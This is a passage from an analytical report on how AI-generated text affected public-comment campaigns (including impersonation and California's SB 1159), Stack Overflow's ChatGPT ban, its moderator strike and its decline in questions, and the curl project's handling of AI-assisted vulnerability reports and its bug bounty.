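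A hundred replies would have narrowed the random error to about ten percentage points either way, but the people who replied might still have differed from those who didn't. CiviClick's records might be more conclusive if they show when each person opened the page and pressed send.

Advocates for the rules have also tried Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, which lets residents look for their names among the comments and report any they did not authorise. The site traces most of the comments to bulk submissions by CiviClick and a second firm, Swing Strategies of Sacramento. It does not publish the number of reports it has received. That number would show that the problem went beyond three people, but not what share of the emails were false, because residents who did send the letters they find have no reason to contact the site.

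### Whether the emails decided the vote

Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, since most agenda items draw at most a handful of comments. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article in a trade magazine for political consultants, where both he and CiviClick had good reason to exaggerate.

The board also faced a lot of other pressure. The US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if it penalised gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. Supporters had organised too, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate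 AI* mentions thousands of comments in favour.

Board member Janet Nguyen said the rules would punish ordinary people. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that she wished the plan were "more carrot than stick". Both could plausibly have had these concerns without the emails. The vote was 7–5 against the rules, so two opponents would have had to switch sides to give them a majority. The emails could have swayed two people, but the threatened lawsuit or the objections from city halls could just as easily have done so.

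### North Carolina

CiviClick's platform also carried a campaign that failed badly. In July 2025 the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails in favour of a gas pipeline expansion by the company Williams. The county couldn't approve or block the project, but both sides wanted to show federal regulators that they had its support. Soraghan (2025) reports in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that commissioner Dan Besse counted 1,000 to 1,500 messages. They were nearly identical. One came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com", and some arrived at 3 a.m.

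Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, wrote back to a few of the senders, who said they had sent nothing. Williams suggested that people might have forgotten. But Mike Atchie, a Williams community relations employee, told the board that supporters had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", and would not confirm that each had agreed to the specific message. This could also explain some of the denials in California. A real person may have ticked a box about affordable energy a year earlier and never seen or agreed to the letter that later went out under their name. Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick was only "a conduit" for other people's campaigns.

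The Forsyth County emails repeated wording and used people's names falsely, or at best with very loose consent. If anyone used the AI message generator, it did a poor job. The board of four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously for a resolution asking federal officials to deny the permit unless they resolved the board's safety and environmental concerns, though Besse had not been confident of getting even four votes. The commissioners were worried about safety and electricity rates, but Martin said the emails also made people wonder what else the company was being untruthful about.

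### The San Francisco Bay Area

The evidence of false names is stronger in the Bay Area. The Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to email board members of the regional air district. The emails asked for more study of the economic effects of air-quality rules, including one that would phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business association, organised the coalition.

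The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten of the 85 were sent without the consent of the people named, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One San Pablo resident told the newspaper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." It is unknown how much of the wording, if any, a language model produced.

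In spring 2026, district staff recommended that the board delay the water heater rule by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) links that recommendation to the apparent local opposition and reports that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not say what the money was for. The payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded the emails, because the Chronicle had already exposed them by March.

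Both sides in these disputes commonly ask supporters to send prepared letters. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invites readers to send one in favour of those rules.

### Washington State

The largest of these disputes involved almost no writing. Washington's legislature lets anyone register online as "pro" or "con" before a committee hearing on a bill. The form includes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated entries, but does not check the name, address and contact details people enter. In February 2026, a bill to tax incomes above $1 million drew 61,359 sign-ins against it in the Senate and 115,028 in the House, according to the radio station KVI. The previous record was about 40,000.

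Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say "CON" List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* listed 15,573 duplicates among the Senate entries and 22,251 among the House entries, nearly 38,000 in all. The group, which campaigned for the tax, also confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins. The victims included a senator sponsoring the bill and a union official whose name was submitted at 4:32 a.m. while he was asleep. The group conceded that some duplicates could be different people with common names.

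Impersonation happened, but it doesn't explain the scale of the opposition. Subtracting every duplicate the group found leaves about 93,000 entries against the bill in the House, more than twice the old record. More duplicates may have arrived after the group's count. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis of 123,289 House entries, set aside names that appeared only at night and still found about ten opponents for every supporter.

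The blogger also found a suspicious batch of sign-ins supporting the tax. It contained 934 names entered over five hours one night, and none appeared twice, though simulations predicted about 60 repeats. Another test is less convincing because it treats overnight names as suspect if they don't also appear in the daytime, and someone who signs in only once, at night, would have no daytime entry. None of these tests can show whether people entered their own names.

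Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system, but the published evidence points to repeated entries and false names. Someone may have used a program to fill in the form, but a language model would have had little to write because the form mostly required a name and a position.

### Why numbers matter more to a board

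The number of comments carries little legal weight at a federal agency, but local boards often consist of politicians. The members who voted on the South Coast rules included county supervisors, a mayor and a city councilwoman, who need to win elections. If thousands of voters seem angry about the price of a water heater, a politician can reasonably treat that as a reason to vote no, even if none of the emails contains a new fact.

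Politicians have also relied on effort as a signal. If AI removes that signal, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" asked Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor of West Sacramento, in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Twenty thousand emails are only about one for every 850 residents of the South Coast district, but they look overwhelming because the board is used to receiving five.

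Outsiders also have a harder time noticing a false letter when it goes to a board member's inbox than when it goes to a federal docket, most of which anyone can search online. The Bay Area emails went directly to members, and the public learned what was in them only through a records request.

But politicians don't always side with the majority of public comments. Washington's Senate passed the income tax 27–22 despite the record opposition. The Forsyth County commissioners discovered the problem by replying to a few constituents, which is easy for a county commissioner but would be unusual for a federal agency with 40,000 comments.

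### Investigations and a new California law

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). (Astroturfing means making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion.) Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026) announced in February that the chief clerk of the House was investigating the sign-ins and that legislators had alerted the state attorney general.

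California has since enacted Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159. It passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" for the purposes of the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

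People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". For example, a resident could ask a chatbot to draft an objection to a building next door, but having it object to every building in the county would probably exceed that limit.

The law fills a gap, since California's existing bot law covers only sales and elections. But the new ban applies only when someone uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails even if all of them were forged, though other laws on fraud or identity theft might have. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), those tools cover images, audio and video, so they are little use for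 checking emails.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, arguing that it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. They were responding to a version that did not yet ban impersonation or protect people's own use of AI.

### New checks on commenters

The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments and a requirement that every sender prove they are human. Neither was in place by early June 2026, when the district still invited comments by ordinary email in a hearing notice (South Coast AQMD, 2026). Washington's House has also promised improvements to its sign-in system.

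Plummer, who wants the campaigns investigated, worries that such safeguards will discourage people from commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggests asking for something small, such as a ZIP code, to avoid collecting sensitive data. That would do little against an advocacy platform, which probably has everyone's ZIP code already. Emailing each named sender a link to confirm the comment would be a better test of consent, provided the address belongs to that person. It would also work whether or not a language model wrote the letter.

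## Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. It banned generated answers almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but its main problem since then has been a lack of new questions. Anyone may still ask one, but people posted only 969 in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

### How the site worked

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and is the largest site in Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites run by a single company. Anyone can publicly ask or answer a question. Readers vote answers up or down, and the highest-rated ones appear first. A programmer who gets the same error message as an earlier asker, even two years later, can find the solution through a search engine instead of asking again.

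*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site divides up its work. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. With enough points they can edit other people's posts, and later close or delete them by agreement with other experienced users. They may, for example, close a question that repeats an old one. The community also elects a small number of moderators, who can act alone and deal with harder cases. There were 27 moderators in April 2024, according to one of them, lunarwatcher, in *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024). Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018) points out that people who complain about "mods" often mean the experienced users.

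Stack Overflow depended on volunteers who wrote answers and volunteers who checked them, and it rewarded both with points and status.

### The ban on generated answers

After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, many new users began pasting its answers into Stack Overflow to collect points quickly, according to Wu and colleagues. The site banned the practice in December. Candid.Technology's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT* reports that it did so because too few of the answers were correct, yet they usually looked good and were very easy to produce. In its announcement, Stack Overflow called the answers "substantially harmful" to the site and to people looking for correct answers. The ban covered everything except the "about me" text in user profiles, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*.

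Voting works well against answers that are obviously bad, because readers can dismiss them in seconds. But someone may have to run the code to discover that a fluent answer is wrong. If a chatbot user can post an answer every ten seconds and an expert needs ten minutes to test each one, it would take 60 experts to keep up with that user.

The ban on ChatGPT answers let moderators delete an answer because of where it came from, without first finding a mistake in it. It would also remove some correct answers, but readers could still ask ChatGPT themselves.

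Generated text clearly caused this barrier. The ban came almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, the stated reason matches what volunteers saw, and no one has shown that the site used the ban as an excuse to carry out an earlier plan.

### The 2023 instruction and the strike

Moderators could enforce the ban only if they could recognise generated text. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told them to stop suspending people for using AI, and to ignore or decline reports that relied on detectors or intuition. Under the full instructions, which Stack Exchange (2023) published that July, the only valid evidence was a freely given admission, which included leaving a chatbot's stock phrases in a pasted answer.

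The company had tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT, and the detectors wrongly flagged about a third of them. It also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict, while the figure for the United States was 0.6. The company took this as a sign of bias against non-native English speakers. A commenter replied that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries, which the company's figures could not rule out.

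Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers. This was reasonable in principle, but moderators first had to establish that the answers were poor, which the ban had spared them from doing. Many moderators also said they had relied mainly on signs of AI use they had identified themselves, and resented the suggestion that they had blindly followed detectors. The company made matters worse by publishing a shorter version of the policy the next day and keeping the full instruction secret.

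The moderators' strike began on 5 June. Strikers stopped moderating, many ordinary users stopped posting and voting, and volunteers turned off a program that detects spam. A moderator told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023).

Wu and colleagues argue that AI set off the strike but that years of distrust had made it possible. They read 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 users, moderators and former employees. Many of them brought up 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. In 2023 the company had also stopped publishing its "data dump", a free copy of everything on the network. One former moderator thought that the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015.

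The interviews took place at least a year after the strike, and the researchers recruited partly through a chat server that moderators had set up for the strike. People who had long been angry with the company were probably more likely to take part, but the messages from 2023 contain the same grievances. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the strike as a power struggle between the company and the community, in which moderators used the platform's own features to oppose the policy.

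The two sides announced a settlement on 2 August, and the strike ended five days later. The company withdrew the May instruction and apologised to moderators who felt that it had accused them of racism. Stack Exchange issued an interim policy that month that let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones. The list of signs was secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would have taught people how to avoid detection. The company also agreed to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy.

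Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers outlasted the strike, which settled who could enforce it and on what evidence. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat posts up to November 2025 as mostly human because of the ban, although they call it "imperfectly enforced".

### The number of questions

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts the questions posted each month, using Stack Overflow's database, which anyone can query.

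| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

October 2026 had reached 808 questions by the 24th, so it was heading for about 1,000.

The database leaves out deleted questions, so each month's count keeps falling for a while after the month ends. One report put July 2026 at 1,442 questions. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gave 1,304 in mid-August, and by late October the count for July had fallen to 1,175. The September figure will probably fall too. Older months have already lost most of the questions they will lose, so the real decline is probably slightly steeper than the table suggests.

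Stack Overflow was in decline long before ChatGPT. Monthly questions fell by about 98,000 between the peak and November 2022, and have fallen by about 108,000 since, so nearly half of the drop came before ChatGPT. But the earlier drop took more than eight years, averaging about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would have received roughly 82,000 questions in September 2026, instead of 969. The decline may have been steeper than average just before ChatGPT, which would lower this estimate, but only a far steeper decline would explain the actual figure.

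### Studies of the fall

Comparison with similar sites gives a better estimate of ChatGPT's early effect. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with four platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect: its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all five sites equally, such as a holiday.

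An earlier version of a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. The version published in 2024 put the decline at 25% within six months, with the largest falls in the most widely used programming languages, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). Both estimates use other sites for comparison, so they are too low if some people on those sites also switched to ChatGPT.

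*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared the periods before and after the release, without using another site as a control. Questions with an accepted answer fell 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187, and questions about Python fell 22%. These figures include any decline that would have happened without the release.

Han and colleagues followed the site for much longer. They had no comparison site either, but they extended the trend from the two years before ChatGPT and compared it with the actual number of questions. After three years, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the trend. The raw counts fell by more, about 96% over roughly the same period, partly because the trend was already heading down.

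They also used a language model to sort 54,600 Python questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later. The intermediate share fell from 53% to 35%, and the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%.

People now ask fewer advanced questions, even though these make up a larger share of the total. If the mix for Python applies to the whole site, basic questions fell by about 99% between November 2022 and December 2025, from about 36,500 to about 280, and advanced ones fell by about 86%, from about 16,400 to about 2,240.

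The sorting by difficulty is also rougher than it looks from the figures. Four trained people rated 324 questions to provide a standard for the model, and all four agreed on only 124 of them. Han and colleagues therefore checked the result with a cruder measure, the number of branches and loops in the posted code. That number rose too, but after three years it was only about 4.9% above the earlier trend. People may also write longer and more careful questions because they have already tried a chatbot and need to explain why its answer failed.

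The loss of easy Python questions was concentrated in topics the site had already covered heavily. Larger languages also tended to lose questions faster than smaller ones such as Prolog and Fortran, although the amount of earlier material explained only about a quarter of the variation between languages. Han and colleagues did not separate duplicates from other questions. But easy questions on familiar topics are the most likely to be duplicates, so duplicates probably fell at least as fast as the rest.

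### Why people stopped asking

People may have left Stack Overflow because bad AI-generated answers drove them off, or because they began asking chatbots their questions instead. The evidence mostly supports the chatbot explanation.

Bad answers were a nuisance in the winter of 2022–23, but they seem to have become rare while the decline continued. In June 2023 Philippe, the company's vice-president for community, guessed in *GPT on the platform* that the site was receiving 10 to 15 answers written by GPT in a typical day, far fewer than two months before. The company had a reason to play the problem down, because it was then defending its order to the moderators. The estimate also depends on the company's ability to recognise generated text, which it had just told moderators was poor. Even so, the true number would have to be many times higher to dominate a site that still received about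 580 questions a day in December 2024.

The decline sped up after bad answers became rare, whereas it should have eased if they were the main cause. The monthly count fell by 77% between December 2024 and December 2025, and by another 77% in the next nine months.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in the company's annual survey said they used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The company had conceded as early as the strike that many programmers were asking AI tools instead of the site's users. The questions that disappeared fastest were also the ones a chatbot should answer best, easy problems that people have discussed thousands of times. Bad answers would have given people little reason to stop asking easy questions first, since wrong answers to hard questions are more difficult to spot.

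ChatGPT did not replace public forums to the same extent everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information that a model could supply with other Reddit communities. It found no decline in the six months after ChatGPT's release and ruled out a fall larger than 3.4%. Other researchers have found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities, so the evidence is mixed, but Reddit has seen nothing like the collapse of Stack Overflow.

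One reason may be that programmers took up chatbots early. Stack Overflow also asks for self-contained questions with one best answer, and discourages conversation. These rules made its archive unusually useful, but also made the site easy to replace with a chatbot. Someone who goes to Reddit for company as well as information has less reason to switch.

People who answered questions may have left for different reasons from those who asked them. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which new users reduced their activity most, and another that found large decreases in the number and quality of answers, particularly among heavy users. Those users may have lost their motivation or sense of belonging. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports more recent research on the departure of experts. Huxiu suggests that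 generated answers made expert work harder to recognise, and so less rewarding. If so, bad answers harmed the site partly by discouraging the people who answered. With fewer experts, the forum would also have been slower to reply, which would have sent more questioners to chatbots.

### Strict moderation

Stack Overflow's users were often unwelcoming. In April 2018 the company admitted that too many people, especially newer coders, women and people of colour, found the site "a hostile or elitist place", according to Dice's *Stack Overflow Says It's Time for Tech Pros to Act Nice*. Huxiu dates the stricter moderation to 2014 and says other users closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions.

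Since 2014 was also the peak year, strict moderation is a plausible cause of the slow decline that followed, though probably not the only one. A good archive reduces the need for new questions, because most people with a common problem can find an old answer. Closing duplicates was meant to have this effect, so some of the fall before 2022 may have been a sign that the site was working.

Moderation explains the collapse after 2022 much less well. Users had complained about it for years, and nothing about it changed in late 2022 that could explain why the number of questions fell by five-sixths in about two years. But it may have made the collapse worse. Beginners who had put up with rude replies because they had nowhere better to ask could now get instant answers from a chatbot, without the risk of having a question closed as a duplicate. A friendlier site might have kept more of them, though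 there is no obvious way to test this now.

Some of the site's most committed users left over the company's behaviour. Several moved to Codidact, a non-profit alternative that volunteers started to build after the 2019 dispute. Codidact stayed small, and its volunteers had too little time to give it. One person involved told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

### Selling the archive

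The chatbots that replaced Stack Overflow were trained partly on its posts. AI developers now tend to keep their training data secret, but Stack Exchange posts were a core part of the data for the last generation of models with published sources, according to Han and colleagues. They mention Meta's LLaMA model and The Pile, a public collection of training text. Volunteers had written those posts for other programmers, and most didn't know that a model would later give the same answers in private.

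The posts carry a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone, including companies, to reuse them if they give credit. Contributors complained to Wu and colleagues that chatbots give none. Many did not mind the company making money from the archive, but objected more to the missing credit and to the company holding back the free copies that researchers and offline libraries used. DevClass reported that the company promised in the strike settlement to keep providing these copies but planned to charge for access in connection with AI models, a condition some users considered incompatible with the licence.

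In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring the site's knowledge into OpenAI's models. It told users that the work was at a very early stage (Stack Overflow, 2024). Some users deleted their answers in protest, and the company banned them, according to *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. In the company's view, deleting a good answer damages the archive for everyone. But users had few other ways to object, since they had already given up most of their control under the licence.

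Stack Overflow now licenses its data as a regular business. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told MLOps Community that AI developers work with the company "in an official capacity by licensing our data". It advertises Stack Data Licensing as a source of decades of technical knowledge for improving AI models, and Stack Internal as a way to supply knowledge to companies' own AI systems.

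This helps explain how a site with fewer than a thousand questions a month can belong to a functioning business. In October 2026 the company's head of community replied that predictions of its death confused a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge and the company behind it (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). That is a fair defence of the company and of the 60 million questions and answers in its archive, but it does not explain where new ones will come from. Answers about software go out of date, so an archive that nobody adds to should become less valuable to AI developers each year.

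### Whether later models will suffer

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether fewer public answers make later models worse. There is good reason to worry, because models do worse on subjects with little training text. Han and colleagues cite research that found this for rare programming languages and for human languages with little written material. A new programming tool also starts with little written about it, and programmers who would once have discussed its faults on Stack Overflow now mostly discuss them with a chatbot.

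Public questions also contained information that manuals lack. KIberblick points out that an answer on the site had a date, objections from other users, and often a warning that the solution stopped working in a certain version. In a private conversation with an AI, the user may find out that the answer was wrong and close the window, so nobody else learns of the error.

But models can also learn from documentation and published code, though KIberblick considers it an open question whether these are enough. AI developers may also have private records of what users asked and whether the answer helped, if their terms allow them to keep these. Huxiu expects some formerly public knowledge to end up in such records. If the records are an adequate replacement, the models may not get much worse. The people who lose out would be those who cannot see the records, including independent researchers,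 smaller developers, and beginners who used to learn by reading other people's questions.

Any harm should appear first in questions about new software, since the old answers still exist. The site has continued to receive some questions about new software. For example, the share of Python questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release, but only to 0.15%. A useful test would compare how well models answer questions about tools released before and after the collapse, using pairs of tools with equally good documentation and similar amounts of published code.

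## Vulnerability reports to the curl project

While Stack Overflow was receiving fewer questions, the curl project was receiving more vulnerability reports than its maintainers could comfortably handle. curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet, and it is installed on billions of devices, including phones and cars. It is open source, so anyone may read its code and propose changes, and a small group of maintainers decides which changes to accept. Anyone may also report a security flaw, or vulnerability. In 2025 many of these reports described nonexistent flaws that a language model had generated. In 2026 most of the reports described real defects, and the maintainers' workload increased.

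### The bounty and the work behind it

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) how the team handles a vulnerability report. Someone submits it through HackerOne, a website that manages such reports for many organisations, and at first only the sender and curl's security team can see it. The team had seven members at the time, and one of them usually replied within an hour. Several members then check whether the claim is true, which takes hours to days. They reject most reports and move any that describe ordinary bugs to a public list.

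A real vulnerability takes more work. The team and the reporter agree on how serious it is (low, medium, high or critical) and write a fix. The maintainers also identify the affected versions of curl, write an advisory for users, and assign the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the new version is released, they privately warn the makers of open-source operating systems.

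In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Stenberg put the usual reward at about $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid most of the money. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column about open-source projects, gives final totals of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

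By late 2024 the bounty had received 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs. Nearly all the rest were neither. This didn't bother Stenberg much at the time, because he could usually dismiss a very bad report within minutes. He worried more about long reports that looked good, which could take the team much more time to disprove.

### Invented flaws

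Language models are very good at producing long, polished reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, debunks one such report. The function blamed in the report does not exist in curl, the crash it described does not happen, and the sender's record of a debugging session was made up.

In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were slop and that only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so one report could take 12 hours of work. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

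Obvious slop explains at most part of the decline. Without those reports, the genuine share would have been 5 out of 80, or about 6%, still far below the earlier 15%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other senders, but that they hid their use of it better. He also thought researchers might already have found the easy flaws.

Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (20 December 2025), counted twelve HackerOne submissions in a week, none of which the team confirmed. *Daniel's week* (27 December 2025) counted nine the next week, one of which was real. The longest of the nine was 736 lines.

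HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but a new user can open another account. Stenberg instead tried shaming people who sent slop by publicly ridiculing them. In *Daniel's week* (16 January 2026) he describes a long discussion with one of them, who accused him of ruining their professional life. He thought the accusation was exaggerated and defended the ridicule, but conceded that the sender might be a teenager who had made a single mistake.

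### The end of the bounty

curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Stenberg said that the main aim was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

A HackerOne comparison with other open-source projects that paid bounties gave Stenberg some evidence that curl was unusual. Over four quarters, the number of reports to curl rose sharply, while the numbers for Ruby, Node, Rails and others stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation. But the other projects paid too, so money alone can't explain the difference, and he left that question open.

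People kept suggesting that curl charge a small fee for each report, perhaps refundable if the report was sound. Stenberg thought that handling payments from many countries, refunds and disputes would create even more work. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real flaws. He preferred to drop the reward first, though he didn't rule out a fee later. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that programs could limit AI-generated reports without ending a bounty, but that open-source projects might find the methods harder to use.

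curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the website that hosts its code. Stenberg soon regretted this. As he explains in *curl security moves again* (2026), GitHub's system didn't let the team publish rejected reports, label slop or write notes that the sender couldn't see. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

### Good reports in large numbers

Reports were much better after the return to HackerOne. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to its old level, but reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. The April rate in the table comes from *Daniel's week* (18 April 2026).

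| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 1.7 a week | 15% |
| 2025 | About 2 a week in the first half, 3–4 by September | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours, or about 8 a week | 15–16% |

At the April rate, curl would receive about 440 reports a year, around 65 of them real vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 13 a year before 2025. The team can close an invented report once someone has disproved it, but every real one needs a fix and an advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg says he was spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had started to worry about his working hours for the first time.

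*curl summer of bliss* (2026) then announced that the team would not handle any vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August, except for customers with paid support contracts. The project had kept its inbox open when AI slop was at its worst, and the reports were good by the time it announced this closure.

The maintainers felt relieved within days of starting the break and went back to neglected parts of the code, according to *What the bliss taught us* (2026). No emergency came up, and no company bought a support contract to keep its access. The team had expected many saved-up reports in August, but Stenberg (2026) counted only seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. Some people who found flaws in July may never have reported them, which would have spared the team some work but left those flaws in place.

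The lull did not last. In October curl released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the team had released it a few weeks early because one of the vulnerabilities was serious.

People often told Stenberg to ignore the slop, by which they meant anything that involved AI. In *"ignore the slop"* (Stenberg, 2026), he replied that actual slop had practically disappeared since the spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all of which involved AI in some way, and they were typically correct. Rejecting them because of how people had found the flaws, he argued, would leave curl's users exposed.

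He still complained that most reports ran to hundreds of lines and were repetitive. In curl's disclosure policy, the maintainers now ask people to explain problems "briefly and clearly in your own human voice".

### Whether ending the reward helped

curl stopped paying for reports at about the time that AI tools were getting better at finding flaws, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two improved the reports.

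The number of real vulnerabilities is more informative. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025, five of them real. If ending the reward had only deterred careless senders, the share of real reports would have risen, but their number would have stayed at five. In spring 2026, curl received about 200 reports over a period of the same length, around 30 of them real. Ending the reward can't explain the extra 25 and, if anything, should have lost curl a few, since Stenberg expected some professional researchers to lose interest. The obvious explanation is better tools and more people using them well.

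People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had noticed the same trend. He had asked on social media, where people with the same problem were more likely to answer. But one of the projects was Ruby, whose bounty programme had not seen a surge like curl's in 2025. The programmer Miguel de Icaza saw a similar improvement in code contributions, which had nothing to do with curl's bounty. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he writes that AI-written fixes to his project went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year.

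Ending the reward probably reduced the slop at first. Within two weeks fewer reports were arriving, though some slop had already reached the new GitHub inbox, according to *Daniel's week* (12 February 2026). Stenberg wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new address yet. But the slop did not come back when curl returned to HackerOne in March, so the move to GitHub had not caused the drop.

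Before the bounty ended, AI tools could also find real problems, at least when specialists ran them. In *Daniel's week* (17 October 2025), Stenberg reported that the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. In the same months, people hoping for a reward were reporting flaws that did not exist. The bounty may have attracted people who used the tools badly, and some of them may have stopped reporting when it ended. As the tools improved, even careless users became more likely to report something real.

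My best guess is that the tools caused most of the improvement, but a project that kept its bounty throughout would be a better test. If slop disappeared there too, ending curl's bounty made little lasting difference.

### Minor flaws in public

In mid-October 2026 the team was receiving about ten reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). Stenberg announced another change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). From 26 October, people had to report low- and medium-severity flaws on curl's public GitHub page, and only reports of high and critical flaws remained private. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly rated more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

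Anyone can now help assess most reports. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that a maintainer first labels each suspected vulnerability as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then gives it a severity or decides it is just a bug, and a convincing objection can reopen the question. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. Researchers had been running AI tools over the latest fixes after every release to look for related mistakes. He would like them to do this before the release instead.

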